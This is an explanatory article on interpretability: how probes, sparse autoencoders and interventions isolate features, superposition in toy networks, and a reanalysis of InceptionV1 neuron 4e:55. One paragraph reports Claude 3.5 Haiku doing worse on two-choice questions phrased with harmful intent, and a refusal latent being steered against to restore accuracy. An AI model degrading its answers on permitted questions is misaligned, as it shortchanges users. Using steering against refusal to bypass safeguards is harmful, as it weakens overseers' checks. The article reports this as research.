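# Isolating Features Inside Neural Networks: How Cleanly Probes Can Read Them

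## What a feature is and what it means to isolate one

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Training adjusts this computation until the outputs are good. No programmer decides what any of the intermediate numbers should represent, so nobody can look up their meanings afterwards. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent, and much of it looks for features, which are single properties, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents internally. How far one feature can be separated from the others in the same numbers is still an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on the method.

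The arithmetic runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the one before and produces a new list of numbers. Each position in that list is a neuron, and the list a layer produces for one input is an activation. In Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023, each layer's activation has 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word.

Three numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose an invented layer with three neurons produces the activation (2.0, 1.0, 0) for a recipe in French. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in space, and the usual assumption is that each feature has a direction in that space, its feature direction. The further an activation reaches along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Let the direction for "in French" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), for "about food" (0.8, −0.6, 0), and for "is a question" (0, 0, 1). The recipe is then two parts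 French and one part food:

(2.0, 1.0, 0) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6, 0)

Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, position by position, and adding the products recovers that feature's value. For French that is 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, and for food 2.0 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.6 = 1. The readings are exact because the three directions are at right angles to each other. Three neurons allow only three such directions, so a fourth feature would overlap with at least one of them and disturb the readings.

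The general form of this picture is the linear representation hypothesis: an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where h(x) is the activation for the input x, each w is a feature direction, each ρ(x) is the value of that feature on x, and d is the number of features. Many of the terms can be large at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Matterhorn as its example: a single activation can reach far along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" as well.

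Whether the hypothesis is true depends on how much it claims. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by the end of 2025, a substantial share of them to justify a method rather than test the claim. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a single direction, has counterexamples. The weak version, that some features are, is well supported but nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one place in the network, one feature and one dataset. Older work shows that results can vary with the dataset. GloVe, a set of word representations from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of one collection of word analogies by adding and subtracting directions, but under 30% of a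 larger collection.

The word "feature" has no settled definition, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) ranks this lack of clarity among the field's most significant open questions. In practice, a feature is usually whatever concept or relation the researcher sets out to measure or manipulate, which is how Lee and colleagues use the term. Some features have more to do with the network's computation than with its input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes learned units that support the same function across inputs but do not consistently represent the same information. So when a search for a feature fails, the method may be at fault, or the network may not use the same categories as the researcher.

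### Four ways of looking

The most direct method is to look at single neurons and note which inputs activate each one. In the invented layer, an English restaurant review with a food value of 2.5 and no French produces (2.0, −1.5, 0), so the first neuron is at 2.0, the same as for the French recipe. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. The network has lost no information here, but its feature directions don't line up with its neurons. Some real neurons are better detectors. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study that found individual neurons for French text. Removing one such neuron raised the model's prediction error by 8% in a network with 70 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect a feature well and still have very little effect on what a large network does.

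A probe is a small model trained on activations to predict a property that researchers have chosen. For example, they might label texts as French or not and fit the probe to those labels. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so its weights define a direction. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but they detect only the properties researchers chose to look for, and they show only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Linear probes can read many properties of the input even from an untrained network with random weights. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's score with a control, such as the score on an untrained network or with shuffled labels, to see how the method scores when there is nothing to find.

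Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, need no labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for instance, used an SAE with 16,384 directions for activations of 4,096 numbers. Each learned unit, called a latent, has one part that determines when it fires and another that holds its direction. A researcher or another language model then names a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. SAEs are attractive because they can find features nobody had thought of. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that a latent matches a feature of the network, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

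Interventions change the activation while the network is running and record how its behaviour changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, and ablation removes a direction or a unit. A third kind of intervention replaces the feature's value with its value on another input. Only interventions provide evidence about whether the network uses what a probe or an SAE has found, and they can show that a label is wrong. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes latents that were labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts on which they fired most. Steering them instead produced a contemplative voice in one small language model and a collective "we" in another.

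### Three tests of a clean feature

A detector for a feature (a neuron, probe or latent) can be clean in three senses. It is precise if it fires only when the feature is present, sensitive if it fires on every instance of the feature, and selective if using it to change the feature changes nothing else. A detector that is precise and sensitive resolves the feature. It isolates the feature only if, in addition, no other feature affects its reading or changes when the feature is edited through it.

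Suppose a researcher builds a probe for French in the invented layer, using French recipes and English contracts. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, which is (2.0, 1.0, 0). A text's score is the second number in its activation plus twice the first.

| Text | French value | Food value | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe in French | 2 | 1 | (2.0, 1.0, 0) | 5.0 |
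| Contract in French | 2 | 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 4.0 |
| Restaurant review in English | 0 | 2.5 | (2.0, −1.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Contract in English | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

With a threshold of 4.5, the probe has perfect precision but misses one of the two French texts. Lowering the threshold to 2 gives it perfect sensitivity, but it then also fires on the English review, so its precision falls to two in three. With a threshold of 3, the probe classifies all four texts correctly.

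But the direction is still wrong. Subtracting (2.0, 1.0, 0) from the French contract leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which has a French value of 0 and a food value of −1. The edit removed the French but also pushed the contract away from food, even though the contract had nothing to do with food. This happened because every French text in the training data was a recipe. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that in real models, even where a concept does have a direction, the one researchers recover from a limited set of contrasting examples may contain other factors that happened to occur with the concept.

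Latents are usually named after their strongest examples, which give some evidence of precision but almost none of sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested sensitivity by having language models write new texts with the same properties as a latent's known examples, then checking whether the latent fired on them. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to fire, even though human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Average sensitivity also fell as the SAEs grew wider, across seven variants, so adding more latents does not solve the problem.

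A latent can have the right direction and still never fire when its feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on artificial data with known feature directions. According to Shi and colleagues, 22 features had a latent whose direction matched almost perfectly. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of those latents never fired when their feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded one, as many as 17 didn't. Bal also measures selectivity as the drop in the target feature after an ablation, divided by the average movement of all the other features. A ratio near 1 means general damage. In the invented layer, the edit to the French contract moves French by 2, food by 1 and "is a question" by 0, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. That would count as a fairly specific edit, although it plainly disturbs food.

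Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so researchers have to test a supposed feature by its effect on the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues built such a test from facts about cities and other things. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenters set the supposed continent feature to the value it has when the model reads about Tokyo. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature carries the continent. They then repeat the edit on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The final score averages Cause, the share of cases in which the target answer changes as it should, and Iso, the share in which the other answers stay the same. Including more dimensions in the feature generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so a method could not do well by copying everything.

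On Llama2-7B, in 2024, the best method scored about 60% on cities and other items that were not in its training data, and the SAE about 49%. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40%. The best method had the advantage of being trained to leave the other answers unchanged, but it still could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the entanglement was in the model. This evidence is not conclusive, because the experimenters edited only one position in the text, at one layer at a time. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, reused the questions about country, continent and language and generally found evidence that methods could separate them, though the evidence was weaker in a Llama-3 model. Whether two features can be separated may therefore vary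 between networks.

### How much a result can claim

For all such evidence, Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature can be read from an activation from the claim that the rest of the network uses it. Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, among six claims. In the table, a decoder is any procedure that computes a feature's value from an activation.

| Claim about the feature | What a researcher has to show | What can support it |
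|---|---|---|
| Present | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activation | Any successful probe, or a neuron or latent that detects the feature |
| Accessible | A decoder of a stated kind returns the feature's value within a stated error | A linear probe, where the stated kind is linear |
| Identified | The recovered direction is the feature's own, apart from sign and scale | An SAE, given known true directions or strong assumptions |
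| Able to stand in for the original | The network behaves as before when a rebuilt activation replaces the real one | Substituting an SAE's reconstruction |
| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Steering or ablation |
| Explains the computation | The account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | Interventions that test an account of how features interact |

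The claims are ordered roughly from weak to strong, but Shi and colleagues warn that each one doesn't necessarily imply those before it. A feature can be accessible while its direction remains unidentified, as with the French probe above. A rebuilt activation can preserve the network's behaviour by a different route from the original. Whether a feature counts as accessible also depends on how much error is allowed. Shi and colleagues measure this using R², the share of the variation in a feature's value that the decoder accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always answering with the average.

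Evidence gets scarcer further down the table. In a 2024 substitution experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, an SAE with 16 million latents replaced an activation in GPT-4, and the model's predictions fell to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Causal use is easier to demonstrate, at least in chosen cases. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2025 report in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions without error. Its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when the questions carried a harmful intent, and steering against a single latent associated with refusal brought it back to 93%. This is strong evidence that the latent matters on those questions, but the report doesn't show whether its effect is selective, because it included no broad check of what else the steering changed.

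A small test from May 2026, described by Shi and colleagues, suggests how far researchers still are from the last claim, an explanation of the computation. Researchers assembled ten groups of three to five latents that fired on similar texts, and asked a language model which latent in each group would steer a given prompt. They scored its answers on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.457 when it saw the texts on which each latent fired most, so knowing what makes a latent fire predicted what the latent does only slightly better than guessing. The score improved to 0.381 when the model also saw which later latents each one connects to.

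## A small network whose features are known in advance

When a search for a feature fails in a language model, usually nobody can tell whether the method is at fault. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network on features they made up, so that they can check every reading against the true value. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained such a network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and much of the later theory builds on their work.

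The input to this toy model is just a list of feature values. With five features, the input (0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0) means that the second feature is present at strength 0.7 and the others are absent. Each feature is 0 with a probability that the experimenters set, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network squeezes the list into a hidden layer with fewer numbers than there are features, then tries to rebuild the list. For d features and a hidden layer of width m (that is, m numbers), the two steps are

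h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the true value of feature i and f̂ᵢ is the rebuilt one. The dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation used on the French recipe. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces any negative number with 0, and bᵢ is a constant that shifts the reading up or down. Training chooses the directions w and the constants b to make the loss small:

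L = average of I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f̂₂)² + … + I_d(f_d − f̂_d)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on feature i counts in the loss. The first step takes the form described by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds here by construction, and anyone can read the feature directions from the trained weights.

A network can give a feature its own dimension, at right angles to every other feature, store it along a direction that overlaps with others, or drop it. Elhage and colleagues put twenty features of decreasing importance through a hidden layer of width five. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did the same however rare the features were. With the ReLU, the network stored extra features along overlapping directions as features became rarer, which is called superposition. The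 less important features overlapped first, and when features were very rare, all of them did.

The switch between states tends to be abrupt. In the smallest case, with two features and one hidden number, the second feature jumps from dropped to shared, or from shared to dedicated, as its rarity and importance change. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version of this case exactly, leaving out the constants b, and found another arrangement, in which the network can give two common and important features nearly the same direction and so confuse them. In a larger test, with 400 features and a width of 30, the networks used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of rarities, because they placed the features in pairs with exactly opposite directions. At other rarities, the features formed triangles (three features in two dimensions), tetrahedra (four in three) and pentagons (five in two).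 Several outside researchers replicated the basic results, though a group at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, found that the boundaries between states look quite different when other functions replace the ReLU.

### Signal and cross-talk

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) counts a set of features as being in superposition only if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set and some decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated error. The second condition excludes networks that lose features by overlapping them. The three-neuron layer with the French recipe fails the first condition because its directions are at right angles.

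Suppose that layer also has to store a fourth feature, "is in verse", along the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). An English poem with a verse value of 2 and a value of 0 for every other feature produces the activation (0, 1.2, 1.6). Reading that activation along the French direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), gives 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, though the poem contains no French.

The general formula splits any linear reading into three parts. If a probe for feature i has the direction v, then

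v · h = (v · wᵢ)fᵢ + sum over all other features j of (v · wⱼ)fⱼ + v · ξ

The first term is the signal. The second is cross-talk, the contribution of other active features, which causes interference. The last is a residual, where ξ is the part of the activation that the listed features do not account for. This part is zero in the toy model and almost certainly nonzero in a language model. For the poem, the signal is 0 and the cross-talk is 0.96.

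The probe's direction v doesn't have to be the feature's own direction, so a researcher could remove the error from "is in verse" by choosing a v at right angles to it. But the three features other than French span all three dimensions, so no direction is at right angles to all of them, and every linear probe for French in this layer responds to at least one of them.

### Two features in one number

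How much damage cross-talk does depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues show this with the smallest possible case, in which a hidden layer of one number has to hold two features:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Features present | Probability | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
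|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder errs only in the last row, where the features cancel and it misses both. Its average squared error on each feature is therefore p². The variance of a feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variation that the decoder accounts for is

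R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and at p = 0.01 about 0.99.

A linear probe can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. The best choice for the first feature is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, this probe returns 0.55 when only the first feature is present and −0.45 when only the second is. The probe's R² is exactly 0.5, because half of the variance of h comes from each feature. R² stays the same when the features are rarer, because the probe's error and the feature's variance shrink in the same proportion.

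The same arithmetic explains why training should favour sharing when features are rare. If the single number is given to the first feature and the network always guesses the average for the second, the error is p(1 − p). Sharing gives an error of p² per feature, or 2p² in all, which is smaller whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without it. The exact threshold depends on the model. Shi and colleagues describe a quadratic toy model from 2022 that uses kurtosis, a measure of how far a feature's variation comes from occasional extreme values. In that model, sharing can be the best arrangement only for features whose kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. A yes-or-no feature meets this condition if it is present on fewer than about 21% of inputs.

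The linear probe scores poorly on R², which measures how well it predicts the feature's value. Researchers often need to know only whether the feature is present, and the same direction can detect that almost perfectly. If they call the first feature present whenever h is above 0.5, they are wrong only when both features are present. At p = 0.05, this detector has perfect precision and 95% sensitivity.

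A threshold also fails for other arrangements. If h = f₁ + 2f₂ instead, then h is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the first feature is present when h is 1 or 3. No threshold separates those values from 0 and 2, and the best linear probe for the first feature has an R² of 0.2. A lookup table with four entries recovers both features without error, so h fully encodes the first feature even though no linear probe can read it.

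### Three features in a plane

The triangles that Elhage and colleagues found in trained networks show a different kind of failure. In each triangle, three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The table shows the results when the decoder reads along each direction and applies a ReLU, with all constants b set to 0.

| True values | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
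|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly at any strength, because all the cross-talk is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, they weaken each other, and the weaker one may vanish. When all three are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for an empty input and no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

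In the two middle rows, by contrast, the activation contains enough information to recover the features, but the ReLU decoder does not recover them. Adding the same amount c to all three features leaves the activation unchanged, so the activation for (1, 1, 0) fits any list of the form (1 + c, 1 + c, c). Suppose a different decoder picks the non-negative list with the smallest total. The total is 2 + 3c and the smallest allowed c is 0, so this decoder correctly returns (1, 1, 0). The same rule recovers (1, 0.4, 0) and any other input with at most two of the three features present.

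This is a small instance of sparse optimization, which looks for the simplest combination of features that could have produced the activation. Unlike a probe, it solves for all the features together for each new input. It also requires the feature directions in advance, which are known in the toy model.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

Training can move the directions around, but it cannot make them overlap as little as it likes. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d greater than m, the squares of all the dot products between different directions add up to at least

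d(d − m) / m

The proof uses a square table of the dot products between all pairs of directions, including each direction with itself. The d entries on the diagonal are all 1. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes), and these add up to d, the sum of the diagonal. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal, so it is at least d²/m. This sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the table's entries. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d for the other entries, which is the bound.

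For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5, counting each pair in both orders. A regular pentagon reaches it exactly. Each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees, with dot products of 0.309 and −0.809, so its squared overlaps add up to 1.5 and the total for all five features is 7.5.

To turn the bound into a bound on error, we must specify the decoder and the statistics of the features. Shi and colleagues do this for uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, and no residual. If a linear decoder reads each of the pentagon's features along its own direction, the total squared error is 7.5 times the variance of one feature. The best linear decoder, whose directions are unconstrained, reduces this to 3 times the variance, or d − m times in general. Neither figure applies to a decoder with a ReLU, because part of the overlap then causes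 no error.

In a wide layer, the unavoidable overlap between features is small. The sparse autoencoder from the city experiments had 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions. If that many directions are spread as evenly as possible, any two have a dot product of about 0.0135 in magnitude. The overlap becomes a problem when many features are active at once. With fifty others active at strength 1, the cross-talk adds up to about 0.68 if it all has the same sign, which is enough to look like a feature. If the signs are random, most of it cancels and the typical error is about 0.1.

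### How wide a layer has to be

A guarantee that covers the worst case, in which all the cross-talk adds up, needs much more width than one that doesn't. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study the worst-case guarantee, which requires one fixed linear probe per feature, each accurate to within a set error on every input with at most k active features. The width needed grows almost as the square of k.

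A width of about k² times the logarithm of the number of features is enough. At that width, random directions overlap pairwise by no more than the permitted error divided by k, so the interference from k active features cannot add up to more than the permitted error. It is harder to prove that no other design can work with much less width, even one in which the probe directions differ from the feature directions. If the layer is too narrow, any sufficiently large group of features must include a pair that interfere. By a counting argument, some probe then picks up at least 2k other features, and at least k of those shift its reading the same way. An input with exactly k of those features active breaks the guarantee.

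Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe does not help in this strict setting. Garg and colleagues prove almost the same lower bound for yes-or-no features when each probe only has to decide correctly whether its feature is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if no threshold separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, a ReLU cannot separate them either. The ReLU helped in the two-feature example because mistakes were allowed on the rare inputs where both features occur.

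Sparse optimization needs far less width than one linear map. The width it needs grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. This result comes from mid-2000s work on compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. Going from ten active features to twenty roughly doubles the width that sparse optimization needs, while it roughly quadruples the width that one linear map needs.

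A linear map comes much closer if the guarantee may fail occasionally. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features before drawing the feature directions at random. Most cross-talk then cancels, and a width proportional to k times a logarithm is enough. For 16,384 features, ten of them active, and a permitted error of 0.5, Vompa's formula without noise shows that a width of about 1,200 is enough for a 99% chance that every reading is within that error. The random construction of Garg and colleagues covers every combination of ten active features, and its sufficient width is about 15,500, nearly one neuron per feature. Smaller widths might be enough in both cases.

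| Decoder | Width, for k active features out of d | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map, all combinations | At most about k² log d; at least about (k²/log k) log(d/k) | Values between −1 and 1; the same fixed error limit for every feature; the lower bound needs k small compared with d |
| Linear map with a constant and ReLU, all combinations | Same lower bound | Yes-or-no features; k below √d |
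| One linear map, most combinations | About k log d is enough | Random directions, independent of the feature values; a small chance of failure; little noise |
| Sparse optimization, all combinations | About k log(d/k) is enough | Known directions of a suitable kind, which random ones usually are; exact recovery needs a noise-free activation |

The last row's requirement of suitable directions is a real restriction. The three directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, and they still cancel when all three features are present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) builds the restriction into its version of the linear representation hypothesis. The theory requires few active features on any input and a well-behaved set of directions, because otherwise nothing ensures that the features can be recovered.

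### From the toy to trained networks

So a failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. Prieto and colleagues have since found that, in a network trained on real text, linear probes miss many features that are present. They kept the design of the toy model but replaced the invented features with words, so that each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. At a width of 800, and with a threshold of R² = 0.5, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder, so linear probes alone would have missed almost nine in ten of the recoverable words.

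We can still learn from the failed probe what the network can do next. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinearity, so it can pick out a linearly readable feature in one step. It cannot do this for f₁ when h = f₁ + 2f₂. A network would need more layers to use such a feature, and might never use it.

The experiment on text also showed that interference can be useful. In the original toy model, features occur independently, so interference is mostly noise for the ReLU to remove. But some words tend to occur together, and Prieto and colleagues found that the network placed these words along partly aligned directions, so that "December" in a passage raises the reading for "Christmas", usually correctly. The names of the months all overlapped with one another, and a linear decoder still read them with an R² of 0.98. This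 arrangement also needs smaller weights, and it became more prominent when training penalized large ones, as language model training commonly does.

Helpful cross-talk makes a feature easier to resolve but harder to isolate. The network recovered "Beatles" with an R² above 0.5 in ordinary passages, but close to 0 when it was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the reading in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The decoder's output for "Beatles" is therefore partly a guess based on the surrounding words, and it should be less accurate when the word appears among words that rarely accompany it. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a network has to represent the combination without help from the usual associations.

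It is unclear how much of the rest carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in them but were much less sure about the triangles and pentagons, and Prieto and colleagues got clusters and rings instead when they used correlated words. Vompa's guarantee may not carry over either, because it assumes random directions, and trained networks do not arrange related features at random.

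The toy model also only stores and returns features, whereas a language model has to compute with them. *The Persian Rug* (2024), a mathematical analysis of the toy model, raises the problem that small reading errors tend to grow as one computation feeds into the next, and suggests that networks may work on overlapping features without first separating them. Overlap can also affect the connections between features. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central obstacle to moving from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to explaining the whole network.

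## One neuron that responds to cats and to cars

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model partly to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The best-known is 4e:55, neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google published in 2014. In October 2026, one of the people who made the neuron famous argued that he and his colleagues had misread it.

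In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) collected the photographs that activated the neuron most. They also used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars all activated it. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the neuron was responding to a property cats and cars share, because the generated images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

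The same article introduced superposition with a different example from the same network. A neuron two layers earlier detects cars well, but it feeds several neurons in the next layer that respond mainly to dogs. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing its car feature across the dog neurons, for later layers to recover. The two examples soon merged into one story. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular 2023 explainer, goes straight from 4e:55, as the puzzle, to the toy model, as its solution. The story also had practical consequences, because if neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, studying them one at a time has little point, and researchers first need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

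Gorton tried this on InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), training SAEs on five early layers with two to eight times as many latents as neurons. Earlier work had found neurons that detect curves at particular angles, and some of the latents detected curves at angles those neurons missed. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into latents with a more uniform theme. This is useful evidence that neurons alone give an incomplete list of features, but it doesn't settle the case of 4e:55. The last layer Gorton studied comes five layers before 4e, and a split doesn't show that the mixture was arbitrary, because an SAE with many latents can also divide a sensible broad category into narrower ones.

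### Mixed neurons without overlap

As in the layer with the French recipe, a neuron can respond to two features whose directions are perpendicular. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "car" along (0, 1), so that each neuron detects one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron's activation depends on both features.

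| Features present | Activation before rotation | Activation after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, the second neuron has the same value for a cat as for a car, and the first responds to both with opposite signs. Both neurons are polysemantic. But the cat and car directions are still at right angles, so a linear probe can read each feature exactly.

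Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, because if the dot product of two feature directions isn't zero, at least one neuron has a nonzero entry in both and so responds to both features. A polysemantic neuron, however, is weak evidence of superposition. The informal research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* discusses this distinction.

Such rotations can lose information in layer 4e because it applies a ReLU to every neuron. In the rotated layer, a car at strength 1 gives (0, 0.71) after the ReLU. A car at 0.8 together with a cat at 0.2 gives the same result, so the information about the cat is lost. Features that line up with the neurons pass through the ReLU unchanged. This is the main theoretical reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful in layers of this kind.

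In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Lecomte and colleagues found that training can still produce mixed neurons by accident, even when there are more than enough neurons for every feature. They called this incidental polysemanticity. Because the weights start out random, each feature is strongest on some neuron by chance, and a training penalty that favours sparse activations reinforces that lead. Sometimes two features start out strongest on the same neuron. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, so about five pairs should start out together. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number is still about 0.5.

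If mixing is sometimes an accident, different training should be able to remove it without making the network perform worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) changed which solution training settled on in toy networks. This brought the neurons much closer to representing one feature each, with no increase in the loss. The cleaner solutions had moderately negative constants b.

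A shortage of neurons is therefore only one possible explanation for a neuron that seems polysemantic. Another is that the neuron's examples have something in common that the researchers failed to see.

### The V shape

Cammarata, who has since moved to the interpretability startup Goodfire, now believes that neuron 4e:55 responds to one thing that cats and cars share. He presents this as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata opened a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times and spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might share. His answer was a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

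An explanation based on a set of examples will naturally fit those examples. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and then explains that all of them come from Italy. The example shows that a jumble can have a hidden order, but also how easily a clever person can come up with one. The explanation becomes convincing only if the neuron also fires for an Italian product outside the original list, and not for a red sports car from Germany.

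Cammarata's explanation has passed some tests of this sort. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. Rounded shapes push its activation down. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. A dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The flames and the pool table are the best evidence because neither looks like a cat or a car. Fox faces are weaker evidence because they look like cats. Images of cats and car fronts with no V in them would be the most informative, since they could show whether the V is necessary.

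Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects both cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. Cars activate the neuron under either explanation, so it still has poor precision as a cat detector, and later layers need other neurons to tell cats from cars. It may be quite good at detecting pointed shapes. The same neuron can fail to isolate one feature and come close to isolating another, so the result a paper reports depends on which feature the researcher chose.

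Cammarata also withdraws the example of the car feature among the dog neurons. He says nothing later in the network reads that combination, so the network was not storing the car feature there to recover it later. This was the only such circuit he and his colleagues ever showed, and he knows of no other published example. Its withdrawal matters more for superposition than the V shape does, because overlapping features count as superposition only if something can still recover them.

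Cammarata's broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He applied architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, this shouldn't have worked, because the new network has no more of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car, but he did not find neurons in them that responded to unrelated things. The experiment is good, although its result depends on what Cammarata counts as easy to interpret.

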